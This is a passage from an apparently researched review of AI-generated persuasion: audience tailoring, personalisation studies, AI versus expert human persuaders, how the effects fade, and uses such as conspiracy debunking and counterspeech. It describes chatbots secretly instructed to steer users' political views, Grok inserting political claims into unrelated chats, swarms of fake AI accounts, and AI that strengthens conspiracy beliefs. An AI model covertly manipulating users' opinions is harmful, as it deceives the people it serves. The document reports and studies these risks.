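Most of the models that Jin and colleagues examined more closely had more trouble with strategy than with audience, style or key points. A model can signal an audience or a style with a few words, but conceding an objection and then answering it takes planning. The benchmark does not measure whether an argument that follows the instruction about its audience would persuade that audience. One instruction asks for a passionate case for stricter gun laws, addressed to gun advocates, with a concession and a rebuttal. The reference begins: "We're literally watching our communities bleed out while we debate constitutional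 interpretations!" This is passionate, but it brushes aside a question that many gun advocates care about deeply.

### Gun control for gun owners

As a made-up example, suppose an argument concludes that the United States should require a background check for every gun sale. A version adjusted for the general public might read: "Gun violence tears families apart every day, and our leaders look away. Congress must require a background check for every gun sale, because dangerous people can still buy guns without one."

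A version for gun owners could keep the conclusion and change almost everything else.

| Text for gun owners | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| "If you bought your gun from a dealer, you passed a background check. In many states, someone who would fail that check can buy from a private seller instead." | Content: the gap in the law becomes specific, and the argument starts from something many readers have done themselves |
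| "The same rule should apply to every buyer." | Framing: fairness between buyers takes the place of harm to families |
| "You may worry that more checks would lead to a register of gun owners. Congress can require the checks and forbid the register." | Strategy: the text raises the likely objection and answers it |
| The whole text is calm and speaks to the reader as "you" | Style: plain explanation takes the place of indignation |

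Neither version contradicts the other. A gun owner could read both and find that they support the same law for different reasons.

The second version depends on an unstated audience model, in which gun owners value equal treatment and fear a register more than gun violence. Many probably do, but a gun owner who has lost a relative in a shooting might find the first version much stronger. Information about the individual reader might prevent that mistake.

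### What personalisation adds

Personalisation adapts an argument to one person, using data such as their age, politics or answers to a personality test. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to a good general argument, partly because they have made different comparisons.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported in 2024 that personalised messages written by ChatGPT had significantly more influence than unpersonalised ones, on subjects from consumer products to climate action. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, ChatGPT matched messages to a personality trait, a political ideology or a moral concern, using only a single short prompt that named or described the characteristic. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), the measures of influence included how persuasive people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate. Ratings of persuasiveness are weak evidence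 of persuasion, since people can admire a message without changing their minds.

The best-known figure in favour of personalisation comes from a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent, which would raise an even chance to about 64 per cent. But the figure comes from comparing GPT-4, equipped with demographic data about its opponent, with human debaters. On its own, it therefore cannot show how much of the increase came from the data and how much from using GPT-4.

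Studies that compare personalised AI messages with general AI messages tend to find much smaller effects. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) lists Hackenburg and Margetts's 2024 study among those that found no effect, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies have found little benefit from personalisation over strong generic prompts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personal data added only 0.43 points on average. PsyPost (2026) describes other experiments in which opposing arguments from an AI moved people's political attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but personalised messages and interactive chats did no better than a single generic message.

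The choice of comparison can change the conclusion even within one project. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which personalisation at first looked like the most effective strategy. This advantage did not hold up in a fourth experiment, which included a control group that received unpersonalised answers.

In a conversation, even a chatbot with no data about a gun owner can read what that person types and answer a worry about a gun register as soon as it comes up. The "unpersonalised" group in such an experiment therefore also gets a good deal of tailoring, which may be one reason why adding a demographic profile changes so little.

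The type of data probably matters as well. Age and gender are loosely related to what someone believes about guns, whereas a writer who has been told someone's objection knows exactly what to answer. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* (2026), Jake Teeny, who worked on the 2024 studies, similarly suggests that demographic information may be too broad to be very useful and that more precise information about values and preferences should work better. If so, the positive results for psychological traits and the weak results for demographic data could both be right.

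No synthesis has settled whether tailoring an argument to its audience makes it more persuasive. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), by Teeny and Sandra Matz, is a scoping review, which maps a field without necessarily estimating an average effect. Kellogg Insight's summary of the review reports that individualised messages generally beat generic ones, but that the studies differ in how they gather personal information, what kind they use, how they turn it into a message and how they deliver it. Teeny and Matz also ran some of the most favourable experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled results on AI persuasion, but found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. The evidence is more extensive in advertising, where *How persuasive is personalized advertising* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53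 experiments and found that personalised adverts generally did better than generic ones. This result may not carry over to political argument, because choosing a product is very different from changing one's mind about an issue such as gun control.

For political arguments, a demographic profile seems to add little to a well-written general message. It is more plausible that using people's actual values or objections would help, but there is less evidence for this.

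### Stereotypes and wrong guesses

An audience model that is accurate for a group overall can still be wrong about many of its members. If 60 per cent of gun owners fear a register, a text that dwells on registers doesn't address the concerns of the other 40 per cent and may give them a new worry. The benchmark by Jin and colleagues uses audience labels that GPT-4.1 produced, such as "working parents" and "college students". A model that receives only such a label has little to base its argument on except generalisations about the group. These can mislead, as in the Moral Debater study, where the three conservatives ranked the supposedly liberal arguments first.

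Wrong guesses about the audience can make an argument less persuasive. In the donation experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The paper suggests the results differed because the human writers in the second study wrote for their own demographic group, while those in the first had to write for several.

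Whether tailoring helps therefore depends on how often the guess is right. If a correct guess gains *g* over a generic message, a wrong one loses *l*, and the guess is right with probability *p*, tailoring helps on average only when *p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*). If a wrong guess loses twice as much as a correct one gains, the system has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. In the first donation study, a correct guess brought no clear gain, so even very accurate guessing would not have helped.

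The same experiments suggest that studies overstate the benefit of personalisation when they compare messages matched to their readers with mismatched ones, because part of the difference comes from the harm done by the mismatch. It is fairer to compare matched messages with a good generic message.

Even a correct guess about the reader can backfire. Kellogg Insight notes that people may find too much personalisation invasive. A gun owner probably won't mind reading "If you bought your gun from a dealer", but might find a message that named the shop intrusive.

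### Different promises to different people

Giving different groups different reasons for the same conclusion is common in politics and can be honest, but it becomes dishonest when the reasons cannot all be true. A campaign for background checks might tell gun owners that the law will leave no record of who owns which guns, and tell police officers that the law's records will help them trace guns. Each group would find its version persuasive, and neither would see the contradiction.

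Selective emphasis is a milder form of the same problem. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild*, a field test of AI-written adverts on Meta's platforms, lists it as one of three ways to tailor a message to demographic groups, along with changing the tone and adding themes relevant to the audience. Kellogg Insight gives the example of a politician who has made hundreds of statements. An AI tool could show each voter only the one closest to that voter's values. Every quotation would be genuine, but voters could form quite different ideas of what the politician stands for.

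Someone has to compare all the versions of a message to judge whether one person could honestly assert them all, because checking a single version will not reveal how it differs from the others. A campaign could do this before sending anything, and outsiders could do it if the campaign published every version. Tailoring that exploits people's weaknesses raises the question of manipulation, even if all the versions agree.

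In the long term, Alshomary and colleagues, who designed the Moral Debater, want to give two disagreeing parties a wider range of arguments that covers the morals of both, instead of using each side's morals to win it over. For background checks, that would mean one text that discusses both the families of victims and the fear of a register. Some of the text would be less relevant to any given reader, but everyone would know what the others had been told.

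## How far generated arguments change minds

Ratings of how persuasive an argument seems rarely correlate with its effect on opinion, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed the persuasion risk of its o1 model.

### Measuring a change of mind

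Most of the recent experiments compare participants' opinions before and after a conversation, as the 2025 experiments on 707 political opinions did. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a conversation that argues for one side or to a control conversation on an unrelated topic. Some researchers ask participants for their opinions again weeks or months later.

If people who heard the argument average 62 afterwards and the control group averages 50, the persuasive effect is 12 points. Researchers need the control group because ratings also change for other reasons, such as careless clicking or second thoughts. The rating from before the conversation makes the estimate more precise because researchers can then compare people who started from similar positions.

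Even with a control conversation, someone who has just heard a case for a policy can guess which answer the researchers are hoping for and may give it out of politeness. A follow-up months later is a partial check, because few people would keep up the pretence that long.

Average support for a policy can rise by five points on a scale from 0 to 100 without anyone moving from opposition to support, because everyone may have become only slightly warmer towards it. Some researchers therefore count how many people end up in favour, while others report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers are spread. Results in different units are only roughly comparable.

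### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders so far is a 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes. Their partner was either a human or one of several LLMs, and the researchers did not tell them which. The table shows effects on agreement, in points out of 100, compared with a control conversation.

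| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
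| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. In a direct comparison, they improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

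The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader. Even the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The fourth experiment measured donations, because changing what people do is harder than changing what they say. After chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but total donations differed by a smaller ratio because the control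 group also gave.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), several of the same researchers had LLMs urge people to act on political causes, for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address. In two studies with 14,779 UK adults, the conversations had sizable effects on what people did. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A large shift in opinion is therefore not enough to predict that people will sign, donate or vote. They also note that conversations packed with information did less to make people act, so for the donation experiment they told the AI to focus on what a gift would achieve.

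In these experiments, recent models beat strong human persuaders at text chat with strangers. The results may not extend to doorstep canvassing, where tone of voice and physical presence count. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the human persuaders had to type every word and were slower than a campaign worker with prepared answers would be. Donating up to £1 from a bonus is also a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly direct debit.

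### Slowing the AI down

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words and began to answer in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI match the debaters in some conversations, with replies of about 55 words and an average delay of 92 seconds.

The slower AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the slower AI about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell only about half as much. These results fit the explanation that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information.

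However, the test does not isolate the number of claims, because the limits changed length, speed and claims together. The results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised the debaters' own count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made only about four and a half afterwards. The slowed AI made 12 and did no better, yet an increase from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. Perhaps skilled debaters get more out of each claim, or perhaps something else about long, fast replies helps to persuade people.

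It's also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener, or listeners may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

The researchers also asked participants how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this feeling and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% (0.05 squared) of the variation in suspicion.

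### Do people argue back less?

An argument may also succeed because the listener puts up less resistance. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An LLM wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI has no real opinion, or has a fixed one, which would leave little point in trying to change its mind.

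Tomaino's summary gives no effect sizes, and Chen and colleagues found no such difference in one of their experiments. Their chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. It was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a person or as an AI. The topic may explain the conflicting results, since people who care about immigration might argue with anyone, but few would bother to argue with a machine about an evening run.

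This reluctance probably explains little of the AI's lead over the debaters, because nobody told those participants who their partner was. A 294-word reply within a second or so must have been a strong hint, though. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people might resist less because long, rapid messages give them less opportunity to think of objections.

### Arguments about candidates

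Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion around real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is much smaller than the effect for policy proposals but larger than the average effect of political advertising. The AI did more to win over opponents than to strengthen existing support, and it was more persuasive when it discussed a candidate's policies rather than personality.

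Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The likeliest reason it was smaller in the presidential race is that most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump, while far fewer had thought much about psychedelics.

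Election campaigns made these experiments more realistic, but the conversations were still artificial. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and they heard one side without an immediate reply from the other. A change in how strongly they said they supported a candidate or policy also may not change how they vote.

On balance, the evidence suggests that conversation persuades more than a good written message, but this is not certain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation, while the much larger 2025 experiments did find one. The advantage may vary with the model and the topic.

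### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people answered about the policy proposals, a median of 10 months after their conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

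| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% |
| The 2025 experiments on 707 opinions (GPT-4o) | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues' US election experiment | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Median of 10 months | 14% |

The shares depend partly on the measure. The 57 per cent in the table is based on average answers to three questions on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues also counted the people who supported the tuition policy. By that measure, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40 per cent of it remained.

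Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain an effect that is still visible after ten months. But the follow-up is weakened by the loss of many original participants and the lack of a preregistered plan for this analysis. The donation result did not last. When participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeal had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

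One campaign conversation with a voter in January would therefore have little effect on how they vote in November. Talking to voters shortly before they vote should work better. Talking to them repeatedly might work better still, but these follow-ups do not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or only replace what has faded.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

People in experiments talk to chatbots about politics because researchers pay them to. In ordinary use, they ask about recipes, work and travel, so a chatbot would need a way to bring up politics. In May 2025, Elon Musk's Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and users noticed at once. A company might hope to insert political claims more subtly.

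Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot service of their own, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for about four weeks to get accustomed to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

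- **Covert persuasion:** the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, briefly, and only where the subject fitted in naturally.
- **Open persuasion:** the chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks, and the person then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.
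- **Control:** the chatbot behaved normally, and the final survey included a conversation about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, covert persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift on its own could be due to chance, since its range of uncertainty runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

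The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it connects with everyday topics such as jobs and money. Halfway through, they added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for all groups to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it.

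Rarity does not explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who heard such an argument, then the effect on them was roughly

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

This is twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but changed their minds no more than others did. A likely reason is that the arguments were short. The sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

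Timing probably also explains part of the difference. Participants rated basic income immediately after the open conversation, but some had heard their last covert argument weeks earlier. Among people with a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This group was not random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted. If it had faded as in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, about 7 points would have remained after a month.

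A pilot study on the same service suggests that covert instructions can shift opinion when the subject does come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media and secretly told the chatbot either to stress its benefits for mental health or to be balanced. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks.

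Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They sent about as many messages but were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

The experiment comes closer to ordinary life than any of the others here, but it covers only one issue on one service. Some features made persuasion easier than usual, such as a subject on which few people have fixed views and payment for holding at least ten conversations a week. Others made it harder, because the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to persuade, and participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. An effect of this size could still matter in a very close election.

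### Reach, cost and attention

Few researchers now dispute that an LLM can change opinions in a conversation. They disagree about how much this matters for whole populations, and the disagreement doesn't divide them neatly into camps. Ben Tappin, who worked on the experiments with debaters and canvassers, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers pay too much attention to how persuasive a message is and too little to how many people see it. The total effect of a message is roughly

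number of people reached × average effect on each

Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A message that shifts the views of a million people by 1 point therefore has a much larger total effect than one that shifts the views of 10,000 people by 13 points.

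To estimate the cost of reaching people with a chatbot, Chen and colleagues ran adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one. One version offered a dollar for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advert, 73, or under 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, by the researchers' estimate, 57,000 votes.

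Researchers estimate that AI-generated arguments cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video adverts. Simon (2026) cites nearly the same figures in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But the comparison depends on one assumption about how well each method works outside an experiment.

In the experiments, both the chatbot and a human video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would work just as well in real life, so a conversation that cost $3.68 to obtain gave $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74 per vote. For the video, they asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive outside an experiment, and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. At 5 cents per view, that gives $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per vote. With the median answer, 14 per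 cent, the video would cost only about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently, and both Claude models they tested are now old, so their estimate does not establish that AI persuasion is cheaper.

Other researchers worry more about AI accounts that seek people out than about chatbots that wait for a user. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe how one operator could run thousands of invented people on social media. These accounts could join communities, adapt to each one's language, test many versions of a message and post around the clock. People often take their opinions from what others around them seem to think, so a few thousand fake accounts could sway them by making a fringe view look popular, without having to win arguments one at a time.

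None of the experiments with a single chatbot tests this mechanism, so their results neither support nor refute it. Schroeder and colleagues say the danger depends on how platforms and governments respond. In the main historical precedent they discuss, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this to show the limits of campaigns run by people, which AI could help to overcome. It could equally show how hard it is to reach anyone beyond a small and already interested audience, a problem that making text easier to produce would not solve.

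In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez are more sceptical. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain difficult. They think two other effects of AI will matter more than persuasion: groups with few resources can use it to produce content and monitor others, and governments that control its development can build their own narratives into it.

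Figures on chatbot use give the sceptics some support. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even a small share is a large number of conversations.

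Campaigns can start conversations with voters themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI to converse with voters by text message. The AI can argue openly and at length, as in the experiments that found large effects, but voters can ignore it. If one voter in a hundred took part and moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.13 points at first. Ten months later, the shift would be about 0.02 points if the effect faded as it did in the follow-up. If half of voters took part, both shifts would be fifty times as large.

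## What automatic arguments are good for

A program that can argue for a candidate can also help a student with an essay or talk someone out of a false belief. How much good it does depends partly on what it replaces. A chatbot's case for rescue boats may leave out the best objection to them, but most charity leaflets and campaign speeches also omit the best objection to what they promote. Reading the chatbot's case may therefore be no worse than reading only a leaflet, though it is worse than reading a balanced briefing.

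### Arguments people had missed

Argument search engines put points for and against a proposal next to each other, so that people see more than their own side's case. Wachsmuth's *Applications of Computational Argumentation* describes one, args.me, as it stood in about 2022. The engine held 387,606 arguments, with nearly equal numbers for and against, taken from four debate websites. It stored each argument as a conclusion with its premises. When a user typed "nuclear energy", it looked for those words in the conclusions and ranked the matches.

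The engine ranked arguments by matching words and ignored their quality. When researchers asked 500 people in 11 countries how such an engine should rank its results, they clearly favoured the reliability of the source, which word matching cannot measure.

An argument can also inform people without persuading them. Audiences usually rated Project Debater above its human opponents for enriching their knowledge. But when it argued for subsidised preschools in a 2019 debate, audience support for the subsidies fell from 79 to 62 per cent, according to Wachsmuth. Nobody tested what the audience had learned, and a human opponent could supply what the machine left out.

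Many people now put such questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested both on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

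It is easier to test whether a chatbot rejects falsehoods than whether its answers are balanced. A page of search results at least shows that several sources exist, but a chatbot usually gives one smooth answer, and the user cannot see which arguments it left out.

### Learning to argue

Writing-support tools comment on a student's argument. The student enters a draft, and the program identifies the claims and premises, judges how well they fit together and suggests improvements. The student then revises the draft. Without the tool, the student would usually get a teacher's comments, which are infrequent and come late, or no comments at all.

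In *AL: An Adaptive Learning Support System for Argumentation Skills* (2020), Wambsganss and colleagues tested a tool that gives students feedback on their arguments. Among 54 students, those who used it wrote more convincing and better-structured texts than those who used an older support tool. They had the feedback in front of them as they wrote, so the study doesn't show whether they would argue better without the tool.

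Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice problems (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2024). An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without it, students who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

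The same thing could easily happen with essays, although mathematics differs from argument and GPT-4 is an old model. If a chatbot supplies a missing premise, the student gets a better essay but no practice in finding premises. A tool that only points out that a premise is missing is closer to the version that gave hints. To find out whether such a tool teaches anything, researchers would have to ask students to write a new argument weeks later without it.

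The feedback can also be wrong. *Mining, Assessing, and Improving Arguments in NLP and the Social Sciences* (Lapesa, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) lists writing support among the uses where factual errors, bias and unfair marks do the most damage, because they can leave people with false beliefs. LLM judges have tended to prefer long and eloquent answers, so a student who follows their advice might learn to write longer arguments instead of reasoning better.

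### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence for a benefit comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science*. Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs by emotional needs that facts would not satisfy, such as a wish for control or for feeling unique. The researchers suspected that believers had simply never heard a good answer to their own reasons. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and a general leaflet cannot address every version of it.

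The two main experiments, with American adults, worked like this:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summed up the theory in a sentence, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. Some participants then had a three-round conversation, lasting about eight minutes, with the same model. It had their reasons and rating, and instructions to argue against the theory. The control group talked with it about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.
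4. Everyone rated the theory again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more, a drop of about a fifth each time. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

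The researchers contacted the participants of the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in their beliefs since the conversation. Even if everyone who failed to reply had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Its persistence is surprising, because in most experiments the effects of AI conversations on political opinions shrink by more than half within about a month. The difference may be that voters hear new arguments about a policy every week, while someone who has learned why a photograph looks odd has little reason to forget the explanation.

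The model's claims also seem to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of them and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1.2 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall, although the model had the same instructions to argue against it. This group was too small to show that the method reliably leaves true beliefs intact.

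#### A correction and several repeats

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found that they applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. They reported that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September they released the corrected data as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analysis now covers 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original summary, and the new summary still gives a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasts two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original paper and may change slightly.

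Other experiments support the main finding, which makes it more secure than if it rested on one flawed dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Brendan Nyhan, a sceptic about mass persuasion, as saying he had reproduced the result with students in two independent experiments. The original team ran most of the other replications. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), for example, conversations with an AI reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans who had endorsed such claims, and reduced it more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Whether the AI built its case around information or the person's values made no significant difference.

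In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the conversations work by removing one possible cause at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they roughly halved the length of the replies. It also persisted when they told the AI to inform instead of persuade, and when they replaced the whole conversation with one tailored message. It weakened substantially only when they had the AI try to persuade without using evidence or reasoning.

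The groups in the first of these experiments were only large enough to reliably detect a halving of the effect, so an instruction to inform might make the AI slightly less persuasive without the difference showing up in the results. Even so, most of the effect seems to come from the facts. Participants also do not need to trust the AI as a neutral machine to be persuaded. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a separate experiment with 955 people, in which the effect held among those who thought the AI was a person.

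#### When few facts exist

This method suits old conspiracy theories because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested it on new theories within days of two attacks in the United States, the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Participants' belief in the theories they held fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study.

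This experiment also tested the most natural alternative to a chatbot, a fixed list of the known facts. The conversation beat the list by 5.6 points for the attack on Trump and 6.5 points for the attack on Kirk, which means the list alone achieved only about 1 point. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more often urged caution and asked people what would change their minds.

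It is unclear whether people become more careful about the next conspiracy theory. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attack on Trump with the AI were less inclined to suspect a hidden truth behind a second one. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a shooting at a Michigan church, found no such effect, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

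The main doubt is whether believers would ever start such a conversation. The participants in these studies were paid, and according to the 2024 paper, it is unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI with different instructions can also strengthen conspiracy beliefs in such conversations.

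### Replying to hate speech

Online platforms usually deal with hate speech by deleting posts or blocking users. Counterspeech is a polite reply that answers the post with reasons and facts. *Machines Against Rage* (Bonaldi, 2025) explains that blocked users can move to another platform, respell banned words or become more hostile, while counterspeech leaves everyone free to speak. Some charities have staff who write such replies, but they cannot keep up with the volume, and the work can harm their mental health. A language model can draft replies for them to edit, and most of these would answer posts that would otherwise get no reply.

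In one of Bonaldi's examples, a post says that Britain has enough doctors and researchers of its own and needs no migrants. The reply says that the National Health Service "is mostly made up of first or second generation immigrants" and would fail without foreigners. The reply is courteous and specific, but its claim about staff is almost certainly wrong. About a fifth of the service's staff in England are foreign nationals, and adding the British children of immigrants would hardly produce a majority. Anyone who knows the figures can use the mistake to dismiss the whole reply.

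Language models also tend to write vague replies. An appeal to treat everybody with respect contains no factual errors, but it could be a reply to any hateful post because it doesn't address a specific argument.

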